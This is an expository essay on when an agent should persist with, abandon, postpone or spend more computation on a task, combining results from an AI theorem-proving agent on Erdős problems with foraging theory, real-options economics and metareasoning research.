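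Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each of six Erdős problems. On five of them, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $138, including failures. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping them all at the first accepted proof cost $202 for the same success rate. Repeated attempts succeeded more often with larger budgets, and three full-length attempts solved these five problems about 96% of the time.

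Changes in the hazard rate, the chance of success per dollar, may explain this. If that rate were constant on each problem, one attempt and three parallel attempts would have the same mean spend at any given success rate. The advantage of the single attempt suggests that the rate rises at first, perhaps because the model builds up partial results that three separate attempts would each have to find. The later advantage of repetition suggests that some runs then get stuck. This evidence is indirect and comes from five problems and a modest number of runs, and the best balance differed between problems.

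Moalla and colleagues also give a hypothetical case in which repeated attempts are clearly better than a single one. Each attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because one quick success ends both. An agent that restarted after every dollar until it succeeded would spend $1.25 on average.

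Persisting with the five problems was also unusually safe, since another system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, had solved all of them and h1 solved each at least once. On the sixth problem, all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out, although AlphaProof Nexus solved it about half the time. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open, it settled eight. An agent working on an open problem should give much more weight to the possibility that it will fail however long it tries.

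### What the summaries keep

Each summary in h1 works as a partial restart. The model keeps its proof file but loses the rest of its working memory, except what the summary preserves. The summary is meant to include the lemmas already proved, the exact names of useful library results, the remaining obstacles, and the approaches that failed. It must also separate facts from beliefs. It can state the contents of the file and the checker's feedback as facts, but it must attribute any other mathematical claim to the model that made it. Otherwise a mistaken belief could pass from one summary to the next until the model no longer questioned it.

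With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, these summaries raised the number of solved problems from 554 to 598 out of 672 on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. They also lowered the estimated cost of solving 554 from $1.96 to $0.69 per problem. The frequency of the summaries also mattered. On 100 of these problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when h1 summarized after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200. Summarizing very often interrupts useful work, but the model's record grows too long if summaries are very rare.

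The detailed instructions also discourage giving up. They tell the model that it has effectively unlimited computing power and that it doesn't matter whether a problem is difficult or open. The model that writes the summaries must leave out any judgement that the problem is impossible or too hard, and record only the specific obstacle. On the six Erdős problems, a single attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same $150 limit per attempt. But the detailed instructions also explain the tools, give examples and set rules for valid proofs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from encouraging persistence.

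Leaving out doubts is reasonable if somebody else sets the budget, as Moalla and colleagues did. It would be a serious flaw in an agent that must decide when to stop, because the model's doubts may be evidence that the target is out of reach. Some of h1's successes came very late, including one after 1,123 summaries. But 11 attempts at a theorem in group theory with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $6,000 and took 255 hours without finding a proof. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later proved it in the same program.

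Persistence is also useless if the agent changes nothing between submissions. Moalla and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the same Lean tools as h1. On one algebra problem, Claude Code resubmitted an unchanged file 170 times, while h1 edited its file after each of 17 rejections and then succeeded.

### A required return on time

An agent with other work available should sometimes leave a task that is still going well. In 1976, the biologist Eric Charnov studied this choice for animals that feed in separate patches, such as a bird moving between trees. An animal finds less and less food as it empties a patch, but it finds none while travelling to the next one. Under Charnov's marginal value theorem, it should leave when its rate of gain falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat", which includes travel time (Charnov, quoted in Dunning 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions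 of Foraging Models*).

For a software agent, this average is the minimum return it should accept on its time. Suppose an agent speeds up programs and has an endless supply of similar ones. Each program takes an hour to set up. After that, the agent finds smaller savings each hour.

| Hours of work after setup | Gain in the latest hour | Total gain | Average gain per hour, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
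| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 31 | 6.2 |

The agent should leave each program after two hours of work. A third hour would still gain 6, but the usual cycle of setup and work gains 7 per hour on average. If setup took four hours instead of one, the best average would fall to about 3.9 per hour and the agent should stay for four hours. Tasks that take longer to start therefore justify more persistence, even though the agent has already finished setup when it decides whether to leave.

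The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, writes that the gain curve must eventually flatten and that the forager must know this curve in advance and learn nothing while it feeds. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* adds that the forager must be sure of finding another patch after it leaves. An agent with only one worthwhile task would need a lower return to justify continuing, perhaps zero.

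The theorem is even harder to apply to a single unlikely payoff. A search for a proof may yield nothing for weeks and then succeed all at once, so an agent that measured its current rate of gain would get zero and leave immediately. It can instead use the expected rate, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the prize. With a 1% chance per hour of winning 1,500, the expected rate is 15 per hour, well above the required 7. If repeated failure lowered the chance below about 0.47%, the expected rate would fall below 7.

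Even the expected rate over the next hour can mislead. Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, points out that Charnov's theorem does not really apply to animals catching individual prey. He uses a corrected rule, building on work by Oaten and McNamara. The forager should stay if at least one plan for the rest of its visit satisfies

expected gain / expected time > R*

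where R* is the best long-run average rate.

Suppose a new program has a 20% chance of containing a serious inefficiency. One hour of testing gains nothing but shows whether the inefficiency is there. If it is, the agent can gain 30 per hour for the next four hours. Testing first and continuing only after a good result has an expected gain of 24 and takes 1.8 hours on average, which is 13.3 per hour. If the required return is 7 per hour, the agent should run the test, even though the first hour alone would not meet that requirement.

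The average rate is hard to measure when the alternatives are also long shots. If the agent has not yet recorded a payoff, its average is zero, and any task looks worth continuing. If it has just won a large prize, it may set the required return far too high.

An agent that spends a long time on a task that turns out to be poor has not necessarily made a mistake. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, modelled an ideal forager that finds food at random moments and updates its beliefs correctly. It stayed longer in poor patches and left rich ones earlier than it would under Charnov's theorem, because it could not be sure which kind it was in.

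### Pursue or quit

In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues designed a task to compare people's choices with the best policy under this uncertainty, which they could calculate. A player has 100 button presses. Each press pays one point with a probability that is fixed for that button but unknown to the player, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The player can ask for a new button at any time without using a press, but can never return to an old one.

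The best policy is to keep any button that has never failed and to drop one as soon as its failures equal or outnumber its successes. Otherwise, the decision depends on how many presses remain.

| Results so far | Estimated chance of success | Quit if at least this many presses remain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes, 8 failures | 53% | 2 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 60% | 12 |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 67% | 39 |
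| 4 successes, 1 failure | 71% | 94 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 83% | 1,385 |

With 50 presses left, the player should give up a button with an estimated 67% chance of success for a new one, even though new buttons average only 50%. The new button may be much better, and if it is worse, the player can soon drop it. Near the end, too few presses remain to benefit from finding a better button, so the player should keep a mediocre one. In simulations, a player following the best policy tried about nine buttons on average and earned roughly 85% of the points from one of them.

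Sukhov and colleagues then gave the task to 3,632 people online, with the best buttons capped at 70%, 80% or 90%. The participants played well in some ways. At least 97% of the time, they kept a button that had never failed, and they tried about 8 to 11 buttons on average, depending on the cap.

But participants were slow to drop poor buttons. When failures exceeded successes by two, they still kept about half of such buttons, though the best policy would already have dropped them all. The tendency may be slightly stronger than this, because the analysis excluded people who stayed with a button after its failures had exceeded its successes by 20 or more. Uncertainty alone could explain the difference in Kilpatrick and colleagues' comparison with Charnov's theorem, but it can't explain this one, because the best policy here already allows for uncertainty. Sukhov and colleagues suggest optimism,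 sunk costs or neglect of the alternatives as possible causes, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Participants also responded wrongly to the time remaining. With fewer presses left, they were slightly more likely to quit a middling button with the same record, whereas the best policy becomes much less likely to quit. They therefore tended to stay too long early on, when they still had time to benefit from a better button, and to quit too readily near the end.

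A software agent can often save an unfinished task and return to it later, which players in this experiment could not do. This makes it less risky to leave a middling task early, if the task doesn't get worse in the meantime and the agent's notes are good enough to resume from.

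## Projects in stages and the value of waiting

An agent that can save its work can split a project into stages and decide after each one whether to continue. This makes some projects worth starting even though they are unlikely to succeed. If the agent can postpone a project, however, it has a reason to wait, because an attempt with a positive expected net value today may have a higher one later.

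### Paying for one stage at a time

Suppose an agent is looking for a faster version of a widely used algorithm. It sketches an idea, builds a prototype, then runs a full-scale test. It earns a payoff of 2,000 only if all three stages succeed, and its fallback is worth zero.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Value of the project just before the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 10 | 20% | 44 |
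| Prototype | 30 | 30% | 270 |
| Full test | 200 | 60% | 1,000 |

If the agent had to commit to all three stages in advance, it would pay 240 for a 3.6% chance of 2,000. The expected payoff is 72, so the project would be worth −168.

If the agent can stop after a failure, it can value the project by working backwards from the last stage. The full test is worth 0.6 × 2,000 − 200, or 1,000. The prototype costs 30 and has a 30% chance of leading to the full test, so it is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 30, or 270. The sketch is worth 0.2 × 270 − 10, or 44, which is positive, so the agent should start.

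The chance of success (3.6%) and the expected payoff are the same in both cases, and only the spending differs. An agent that can abandon the project between stages has an 80% chance of losing just 10 and only a 6% chance of reaching the stage that costs 200, so it spends 28 on average instead of 240. The difference of 212 is the value of the option to abandon, which lowers the break-even payoff from about 6,700 to about 780.

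An agent gets no benefit from the stages if it would finish the project whatever happened, perhaps because it had already spent so much, or if it can't tell when a stage has failed. Suppose the agent checks its own sketches and wrongly approves half of the bad ones, which then fail in the full test. It moves on to the prototype 60% of the time, and only a third of those sketches are sound. The full test is worth 200 at best, the prototype 30, and the whole project 8. The project is still barely worth starting, but the lenient check removes more than four fifths of its value.

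### Which stage to do first

The agent may be able to choose the order of the stages. In the example, the first stage is both the cheapest and the most likely to fail. If the agent ran the stages in reverse, starting with the test that costs 200, it would spend about 220 on average and the project would be worth −148.

To find the best order in general, compare two neighbouring stages, A and B. If A goes first, the agent always pays for A and pays for B only if A succeeds. With costs c and chances of success p, A should go first if

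c_A + p_A × c_B < c_B + p_B × c_A

which rearranges to

(1 − p_A) / c_A > (1 − p_B) / c_B

So the agent should order the stages by chance of failure per unit of cost, highest first. In the example, these ratios are 8%, 2.3% and 0.2%, which confirms the original order.

This reverses the rule for independent routes to the same payoff, which an agent should try in order of their chance of success per unit of cost, highest first. The rules differ because the agent saves most by reaching the end early, and a search among alternatives ends at the first success rather than at the first failure, as a project in stages does.

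The cost in the formula should be the agent's average spending on the stage, which can be less than the full cost if failures show up partway through. Suppose stage A costs 10 and has a 10% chance of failing, and stage B costs 80 and has a 70% chance of failing. If failures appear only at the end of a stage, the ratio of failure chance to cost is 1% for A and 0.9% for B, so A should go first. If a stage that is still running is equally likely to fail at any moment, the agent spends only about 46 on B on average. B's ratio then rises to 1.5% and A's hardly changes, so B should go first.

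Some stages must happen in a fixed order, since an agent can't test a program it hasn't written. But it can often do a small part of a risky later stage early, for example by testing a new algorithm's hardest step on a toy input before writing the rest.

### Starting a project that looks like a loss

In most projects, an intermediate result usually makes the final payoff look somewhat better or worse, rather than giving a clear pass or fail. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when to continue such projects. Weitzman also solved Pandora's problem.

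In their model, the agent pays as it goes, receives the benefit only if it finishes, and can stop at any moment. It estimates that finishing will cost a further C. Its estimate of the final benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. As work proceeds, the mean moves up or down with the results and the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The agent should continue if

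C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over values of at least μ. With 100 still to spend, the rule gives these cutoffs:

| Standard deviation of the final benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the benefit has to cover the cost. As uncertainty grows, the agent should accept lower expected benefits, because it will finish if the results are good and stop if they are bad. In the last row, the expected benefit is negative even before the agent subtracts the cost of 100. A benefit can be negative if, for example, the new technology turns out to be worse than the one it would replace. The agent would avoid that loss by stopping before it finished.

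Roberts and Weitzman illustrate this with oil exploration. Drilling a field may lose money on average given current information, but a fairly cheap seismographic test can still be worth buying if it might show that the field is rich.

An agent that starts a project on this basis should be quick to drop it. In the last row, the cutoff is −104 with 100 left to spend, but it rises to −52 with 50 left. A project with an expected benefit of −100 is therefore worth starting, but if its prospects stay the same, the agent should abandon it long before the halfway point. A long shot has to keep producing better results than expected to be worth continuing, while average results are enough when uncertainty is low relative to cost.

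The same reasoning affects the order of stages. Roberts and Weitzman recommend starting with the stages that give the most information per unit of cost. In their example of an aircraft project, wind-tunnel tests on small models remove a lot of uncertainty while using little of the budget. The test for continuing a project of this kind should be very weak at the start and much stricter near the end.

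Research is optional in some projects. For example, a firm could launch a product now or pay for more market surveys first. The firm should have two cutoffs, one for launching and one for giving up, and keep surveying while its estimate of the product's value lies between them. Further research is most useful when launching and giving up look equally good, because even a small piece of news could change the decision.

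The formula assumes that small amounts of work change the estimate only slightly. Roberts and Weitzman therefore leave out projects that can succeed suddenly, which they suggest calling "Eureka" projects. For these, such as a search for a proof, the calculation of how the odds fall after each failure is more useful.

### When to wait although an attempt would pay

An agent can often wait instead of continuing or giving up. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives an example. A project costs $3 now and has a certain payoff of $3.20. Next period, the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is zero. Investing now gains $0.20. An investor who waits will invest only if the cost falls, so the expected gain from waiting is half of $1.20, or $0.60. Waiting is therefore better, even though investing now would be profitable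 and the average cost next period is still $3.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found how far a project's value must exceed its cost before investing now is better than waiting. An earlier version, McDonald and Siegel (1982), opens with the example of a government deciding whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently damage the park, but a decision to postpone it can be reversed at any time, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

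To derive the margin, suppose that a project costs I whenever the agent starts it and would be worth V if started today. V moves up and down at random in proportion to its size, with a variance of σ² per year and an average growth rate of α. The agent picks a target value, V*, and starts the project when V first reaches it. The agent then gains V* − I, discounted at the interest rate r for the time spent waiting.

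Because V moves proportionally, doubling from 100 to 200 takes as long on average as doubling from 200 to 400. The discount for a fourfold rise is therefore the discount for a twofold rise applied twice, and the only kind of formula with this property is a power. The plan is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^b

where b depends on how fast the value moves and how impatient the agent is. It is the positive solution of

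½σ² × b(b − 1) + α × b = r

A higher target brings a larger gain but a heavier discount. Setting the derivative with respect to V* to zero gives V* = b × (V* − I), so the best target is

V* = b/(b − 1) × I

Suppose the value has no tendency to grow or shrink, the interest rate is 2%, and the variance is also 0.02, so the value typically moves by about 14% in a year. The equation becomes b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before it should start. If it costs 100 and is now worth 150, starting now gains 50. Waiting until it is worth 200 gains 100 × (150/200)², or about 56, in today's terms. If the project is worth exactly 100, starting now gains nothing, but the right to start it later is worth 25.

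The multiple is lower when waiting is likely to reduce the payoff. If the project's value tends to fall by 5% a year, the agent should start when the value is only about 1.2 times the cost. The payoff may also disappear, for instance because a rival claims it first. McDonald and Siegel show that the agent can allow for this by adding the yearly rate of such losses to the interest rate. If that rate is 10% a year, b in the example rises to 4 and the required value falls from 200 to 133.

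The model applies to any resource that the agent can't recover after spending it, but it makes waiting look good by assuming that the agent can learn the project's current value without spending anything. That is true for an investor, who can read a share price without buying the share, but an agent usually has to try a new proof technique to find out whether it works.

### Running at a loss

The same logic applies to stopping. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave, while the price of its product fluctuates. The firm should enter only when the price is above its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only when the price is below the running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between these two points, the firm should stay as it is, whether active or idle. Its decision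 therefore depends on its past as well as the current price, which economists call hysteresis. Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs can create a large gap between the prices at which the firm should enter and leave.

Suppose an agent runs a data service that costs 10 per period and earns 8. From next period on, it will permanently earn either 13 or 3 per period, with equal probability. Closing the service is free, reopening it costs 40, and the interest rate is 10% per period. If earnings rise to 13, the service will make a profit of 3 per period, which is worth 33 at that point. If they fall to 3, the agent will close it. Running the service for one more period is therefore worth −2 + 0.5 × 33/1.1, or 13, so the agent should accept the loss of 2.

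If it closed the service now, the service would stay closed, because even at earnings of 13, reopening would cost 40 for a gain of only 33. So at earnings of 13, it should keep a running service open but not reopen a closed one.

The agent keeps the unprofitable service open to avoid spending another 40 to reopen it later. This can look like the sunk cost fallacy, but the amount the agent originally spent on setup doesn't affect the decision. If reopening were free, it should close the service today and reopen it if earnings rose. A software agent faces a mild version of this choice when it keeps a rented machine running with a large dataset already loaded.

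A search for a discovery can call for the opposite behaviour. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) considers a firm whose research succeeds at a random time, after which it sells the patent at the current price. If that price is temporarily low, succeeding now would mean losing the chance of a more valuable success later. The firm may therefore do best to pause its research even though the expected profit is still positive, and resume when the price recovers. This happens when starting and stopping cost little and discoveries come quickly.

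The effect can be large. The earlier example had a 2% interest rate and 14% yearly movement. With those figures, no costs of starting or stopping, and a discovery every ten years on average, the firm should do research only while the patent is worth at least 1.5 times the break-even payoff, according to Weeds's formula. If discovery were almost immediate, doing research would amount to buying the patent outright, and the multiple would rise to 2, the same as McDonald and Siegel's.

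### Hurdle rates

Companies often express such a threshold as a hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return at which they will fund a project. In McDonald and Siegel's example, a project that costs 100 and brings in 2 a year is worth exactly its cost at an interest rate of 2%. If its value must be twice its cost, it must bring in 4 a year, so the hurdle rate is 4%. At an interest rate of 5% and the same variance, the value must be 1.56 times the cost, so the hurdle rate is 7.8%.

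Firms do seem cautious in this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before investing and often stay in business through long periods of operating losses. Option value explains both habits, but a high hurdle rate alone doesn't show that a firm has reasoned this way. The firm could also set a high rate because it is short of money or distrusts the forecasts of the people who propose its projects.

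A single hurdle rate for all projects would be a mistake for an agent that does exploratory work. An agent with a high hurdle rate would reject the three-stage project for the wrong reason. The project's expected payoff of 72 is less than its full cost of 240, but it is worth starting today at an interest rate of zero.

### Does the information come from spending or from waiting?

Roberts and Weitzman's model and McDonald and Siegel's lead to opposite advice about uncertainty because they differ in how it is resolved. More uncertainty lowers the expected benefit at which an agent should continue in the first model, but raises the value at which an agent should start in the second.

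Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about cost. One is about how difficult the project is, which the agent can find out only by working on it. The other is about the prices of labour and materials, or government rules, which change whether or not the agent works on the project. His example of both is a nuclear power plant in the 1980s, whose builders couldn't foresee the engineering problems or the changes in regulation.

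His example about waiting was of the second kind. To illustrate the first, he describes a project with a $2.80 payoff and an initial phase that costs $1. This phase has a 50% chance of completing the project and a 50% chance of revealing the need for a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project appears to lose $0.20. But the investor would abandon it if the second phase proved necessary, so starting is worth 0.5 × 2.80 − 1, or $0.40. The investor would learn nothing by waiting, so there is no reason to delay.

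An agent should ask what would change its mind, and whether it would learn that by working or by waiting. If an hour of testing would show whether a program contains a serious inefficiency, the agent should lower its standard for starting. If next month's prices or a competitor's announcement would settle the matter, it should raise that standard. When both working and waiting would be informative, it can sometimes do a small, informative stage now and postpone the larger one.

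### Waiting for cheaper AI

AI gets cheaper whether or not any one agent spends money, which is a reason to wait. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt a service today if a cheaper and more capable one is only weeks or months away.

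For a single attempt, that question has an exact answer. Let P be the expected payoff and c the current cost. The cost falls at a continuous rate g, and the agent discounts the payoff at a continuous rate d. Waiting a little longer delays a net gain of P − c, which loses value at the rate d × (P − c). It also saves money at the rate g × c. The agent should stop waiting when the loss is at least as large as the saving, which happens when

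P ≥ (1 + g/d) × c

A 13-fold yearly fall makes g equal to ln 13, or about 2.56. If d is 10.5%, a plausible return for a business to require, the expected payoff has to be about 25 times the cost. If an attempt costs 10 today and has a 1% chance of success, the prize has to be about 25,400, compared with 1,000 to break even.

| Expected payoff of an attempt that costs 10 today | Net value if made now | Best delay | Net value today with that delay |
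|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 18 months | 4.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 13 months | 12.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 months | 26.4 |
| 100 | 90 | 4 months | 92.5 |
| 254 | 244 | none | 244 |

The second row is the 1% chance of 1,500, and its value more than doubles if the agent waits 13 months. The attempt in the first row isn't worth making today, but an agent should postpone it rather than drop it. The fourth row shows that the multiple of 25 is less demanding than it sounds, because once the expected payoff is ten times the cost, an agent loses less than 3% by going ahead immediately.

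### How much the multiple depends on delay

The multiple is far more sensitive to d than to how fast the price falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which lowers the multiple only to between 16 and 23. It also cites earlier estimates for two mathematics benchmarks, a factor of about 3 a year for one and 24.5 for the other, which would give multiples of 12 and 31.

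Prices also fall faster for newer capabilities. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75 times a year when that level is first reached, and 4.7 times a year two years later. The corresponding multiples are about 42 and 16. On price alone, an agent that needs the best model available therefore has the strongest reason to wait. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases these estimates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and open research problems may not follow the same trend.

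The rate d should include everything that makes a later payoff worth less, and the risk of losing a race can easily be the largest part. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that somebody else succeeds first and takes the whole prize. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to d, and the multiple falls from 25 to about 4. For the 1% chance of 1,500, the best delay shrinks from 13 months to 5. OpenAI's large release of Erdős proofs showed that this risk is real for well-known problems. But the adjustment applies only if the agent's owner wants to be first. An owner who just wants to know whether a conjecture is true loses nothing when somebody else proves it, and saves the cost of the attempt.

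Most everyday tasks are even more urgent, and the multiple is large only for work that nobody needs soon. If a bug fix loses a tenth of its value with every week of delay, for example, d is about 5.5 per year and the multiple is only 1.5.

### What the formula assumes

In the formula, the whole cost of an attempt falls over time. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expects the cost of all this to fall much more slowly. If part of the cost stays fixed, the expected payoff must cover that part once and the falling part 25 times. If an attempt costs 10 and half of that is a fixed cost for human checking, the required payoff drops from about 254 to about 132.

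It also assumes that the chance of success stays the same. That is probably too pessimistic about waiting, given that only the newest of the five models tested on the Erdős problems solved any of them. If the chance of success grows at a rate k, the multiple becomes

(d + g) / (d − k)

If the chance improves by just 5% a year, such as from 3% to 3.15%, the multiple rises from 25 to about 48. If the chance grows faster than the payoff loses value, no multiple is high enough, and the agent should wait while that growth continues. The growth has to end, since a probability can't exceed 100%, but an agent with a 3% chance today might reasonably wait for one or two new models.

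The agent must also lose nothing by waiting, know how fast the price will fall, and be able to finish an attempt quickly once it starts. An attempt that takes a year already includes a year's delay, and its later months may get cheaper even if the agent starts now.

Falling prices can also make it worth delaying a project in stages. The search for a faster algorithm has an expected payoff of 72 and an expected cost of 28, so it is worth 44 today. If all three stages become cheaper at the 13-fold rate, the agent should wait about 11 months, which raises the value to 63. The agent should postpone even the sketch, although it is cheap and informative, because the agent wouldn't use the result until the later stages had become cheap enough, and by then the sketch would cost about 1 instead of 10. An early sketch is worth the higher price only if the agent can use the result sooner, for example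 by spending the 11 months looking for a better idea when the first one fails.

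## When more computation is worth its cost

An agent often uses computing power to decide what to do before it acts. For example, it might run simulations to estimate which of two ideas is more worth testing at full scale. The simulations produce no payoff themselves, so they are worth running only if they lead to a better choice.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that a decision-maker should look for the best return net of computing costs. Russell and Wefald developed it in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treating each computation as an action with a price. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation, which assumes that the agent continues in the best way afterwards:

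value of computation = expected value of the option finally chosen − value of the best option now − expected cost of computing

Suppose one option is worth 10, and another is equally likely to be worth 13 or 3. A computation that reveals the second option's value improves the decision by 3 half the time, so it is worth running if it costs less than 1.5. That cost includes delay. If the computation takes an hour and the wait lowers the value of either option by 0.3, the computing itself must cost less than 1.2.

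### When one computation cannot change the choice

Suppose one option is worth 10 and the agent estimates that another is worth 8. Each computation moves that estimate up or down by 1.5, with equal probability. After one computation the estimate is 9.5 or 6.5, so the agent chooses the first option either way. It therefore stops under the one-step rule, however few resources the computation uses.

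Two computations can change the choice. There is a 25% chance that both raise the estimate, which brings it to 11 and improves the decision by 1, so the average gain is 0.25. The agent runs the second computation only if the first raises the estimate, so it runs an average of 1.5 computations. The plan is worthwhile if each computation costs less than 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167.

If the agent can run any number of computations, this limit rises to about 0.208. At an estimate of 11, the agent then computes again instead of switching, and it keeps computing if the estimate falls back to 9.5. It switches only when the estimate reaches 12.5, and takes the first option only when the estimate falls to 6.5.

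*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the one-step rule has the same guarantees for computations as for attempts. The rule errs only by stopping too early, and in the monotone case it is right to stop. This example is not monotone, because the agent can reach an estimate of 9.5, where the rule would continue.

### Looking further ahead

The remedy is to value whole plans of computation, but the agent then needs to know how far ahead to look. Hay and colleagues show that the best plan's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For example, if learning every option's payoff for free would improve the decision by 0.2 on average, and each computation costs 0.001, the best plan averages at most 200 computations.

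A particular run can go on much longer. In one of their examples, the first option succeeds half the time, and the second has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. Before that happens, the two counts can become equal any number of times, and each time the odds return to where they started. An agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth without making a mistake at any step.

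Other problems do have a firm limit. Suppose the second option's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. If the first option's rate is λ, a success is worth 1 and a simulation costs c, the best plan never uses more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations. With λ at 0.5 and a cost of 0.001, the limit is 247. By then, one more result moves the estimate so little that the one-step rule would stop now and at every later point. The agent can find the best plan by working backwards from there.

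This calculation becomes too large when there are many uncertain options. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered policy", in which the agent considers one option at a time. For each option, it finds the best plan that uses any number of computations about that option and none about the others. It then follows the most valuable of these plans for one step and recalculates. In the example with estimates of 10 and 8, only one option is uncertain, so the blinkered policy finds the best plan. The policy can go wrong when the benefit comes from combining results about two options.

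In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy lost less than every other method tested over a wide range of computation costs. The one-step rule stopped improving as the cost of computation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

Ranking options by a reservation value or Gittins index would be simpler still, but no such index can always give the right order, because which option to examine first can depend on what else is available. In another of their examples, the first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either costs 0.2. If a third option is worth −1, starting with the first option has an expected value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third option is worth 1, starting with the second is better, with an expected value of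 1.20 compared with 1.14. As in Doval's example of choosing a school, the difficulty arises because the agent can take an option without examining it.

### Saving simulations for later moves

Game-playing programs must decide at every move whether more computation is worth the time. Many Go programs choose which moves to simulate with UCT, a method derived from multi-armed bandit algorithms. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing simulations is not a bandit problem. A gambler loses money by playing a bad slot machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT simulates unpromising moves too rarely. Bandit algorithms also have no rule for when to stop simulating and play.

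Hay and colleagues modified a Go program called Pachi to estimate an upper bound on the value of another simulation. When the bound fell below a threshold, the program made its move and saved the unused simulations for later ones. Each simulation used on the current move gave up whatever it could have contributed to a later move, as happens with any fixed budget. They could not calculate that lost value, so they tried several thresholds in calibration games. With the best threshold and 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version on a 9×9 board. Saving simulations helped most at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was very small, and the saved simulations added little when it was very large.

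### Programs that can stop at any time

An anytime algorithm is a program that can return an answer whenever the agent interrupts it and that gives better answers the longer it runs. For example, a route planner might start with a rough route and keep shortening it. The agent has to decide when the current answer is good enough.

Hansen and Zilberstein start from a performance profile, a table compiled from past runs that gives the probability of each quality level after each running time. If all runs improve at about the same speed, the agent can use the profile to choose a running time in advance. If they vary, the agent does better by watching the current run. It then needs a profile that gives the probability of reaching each quality level in the next step, given the current level.

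The agent can use this second profile to compute a stopping table, working backwards from the deadline. Suppose a program is improving a plan now worth 40, each minute costs 5, and the deadline is three minutes away. Each minute, a plan worth 40 has a 50% chance of becoming worth 45, and a plan worth 45 has a 40% chance of becoming worth 100. The figures in brackets are expected values, net of future costs.

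| Minutes left | Plan worth 40 | Plan worth 45 | Plan worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Continue (54.1) | Continue (78.3) | Stop |
| 2 | Continue (46.0) | Continue (72.2) | Stop |
| 1 | Stop (40) | Continue (62.0) | Stop |

An agent using the one-step rule would stop at once, because the first minute subtracts 5 for the time used and adds only 2.5 on average by improving the plan. The rule leaves out the much larger improvement that may follow. Hansen and Zilberstein cite a real algorithm for calculating probabilities whose expected improvement is likewise flat at first and substantial later. They prove that the one-step rule is enough when the expected improvement never grows as quality rises and each extra minute subtracts at least as much as the one before.

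The table is optimal only if future improvement depends only on the current quality and the agent can observe that quality. The second condition often fails. For example, a planner may not know whether a 250 km tour is the shortest possible or far from it. In such cases, Hansen and Zilberstein suggest using a bound on the remaining error as the measure of quality.

### Paying to check progress

Checking the quality of a result can also take time or money. A coding agent may have to run a slow test suite or pay for a second model to review its work. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore extend the table to cover both how long to run the program next and whether to then check the result or stop without checking.

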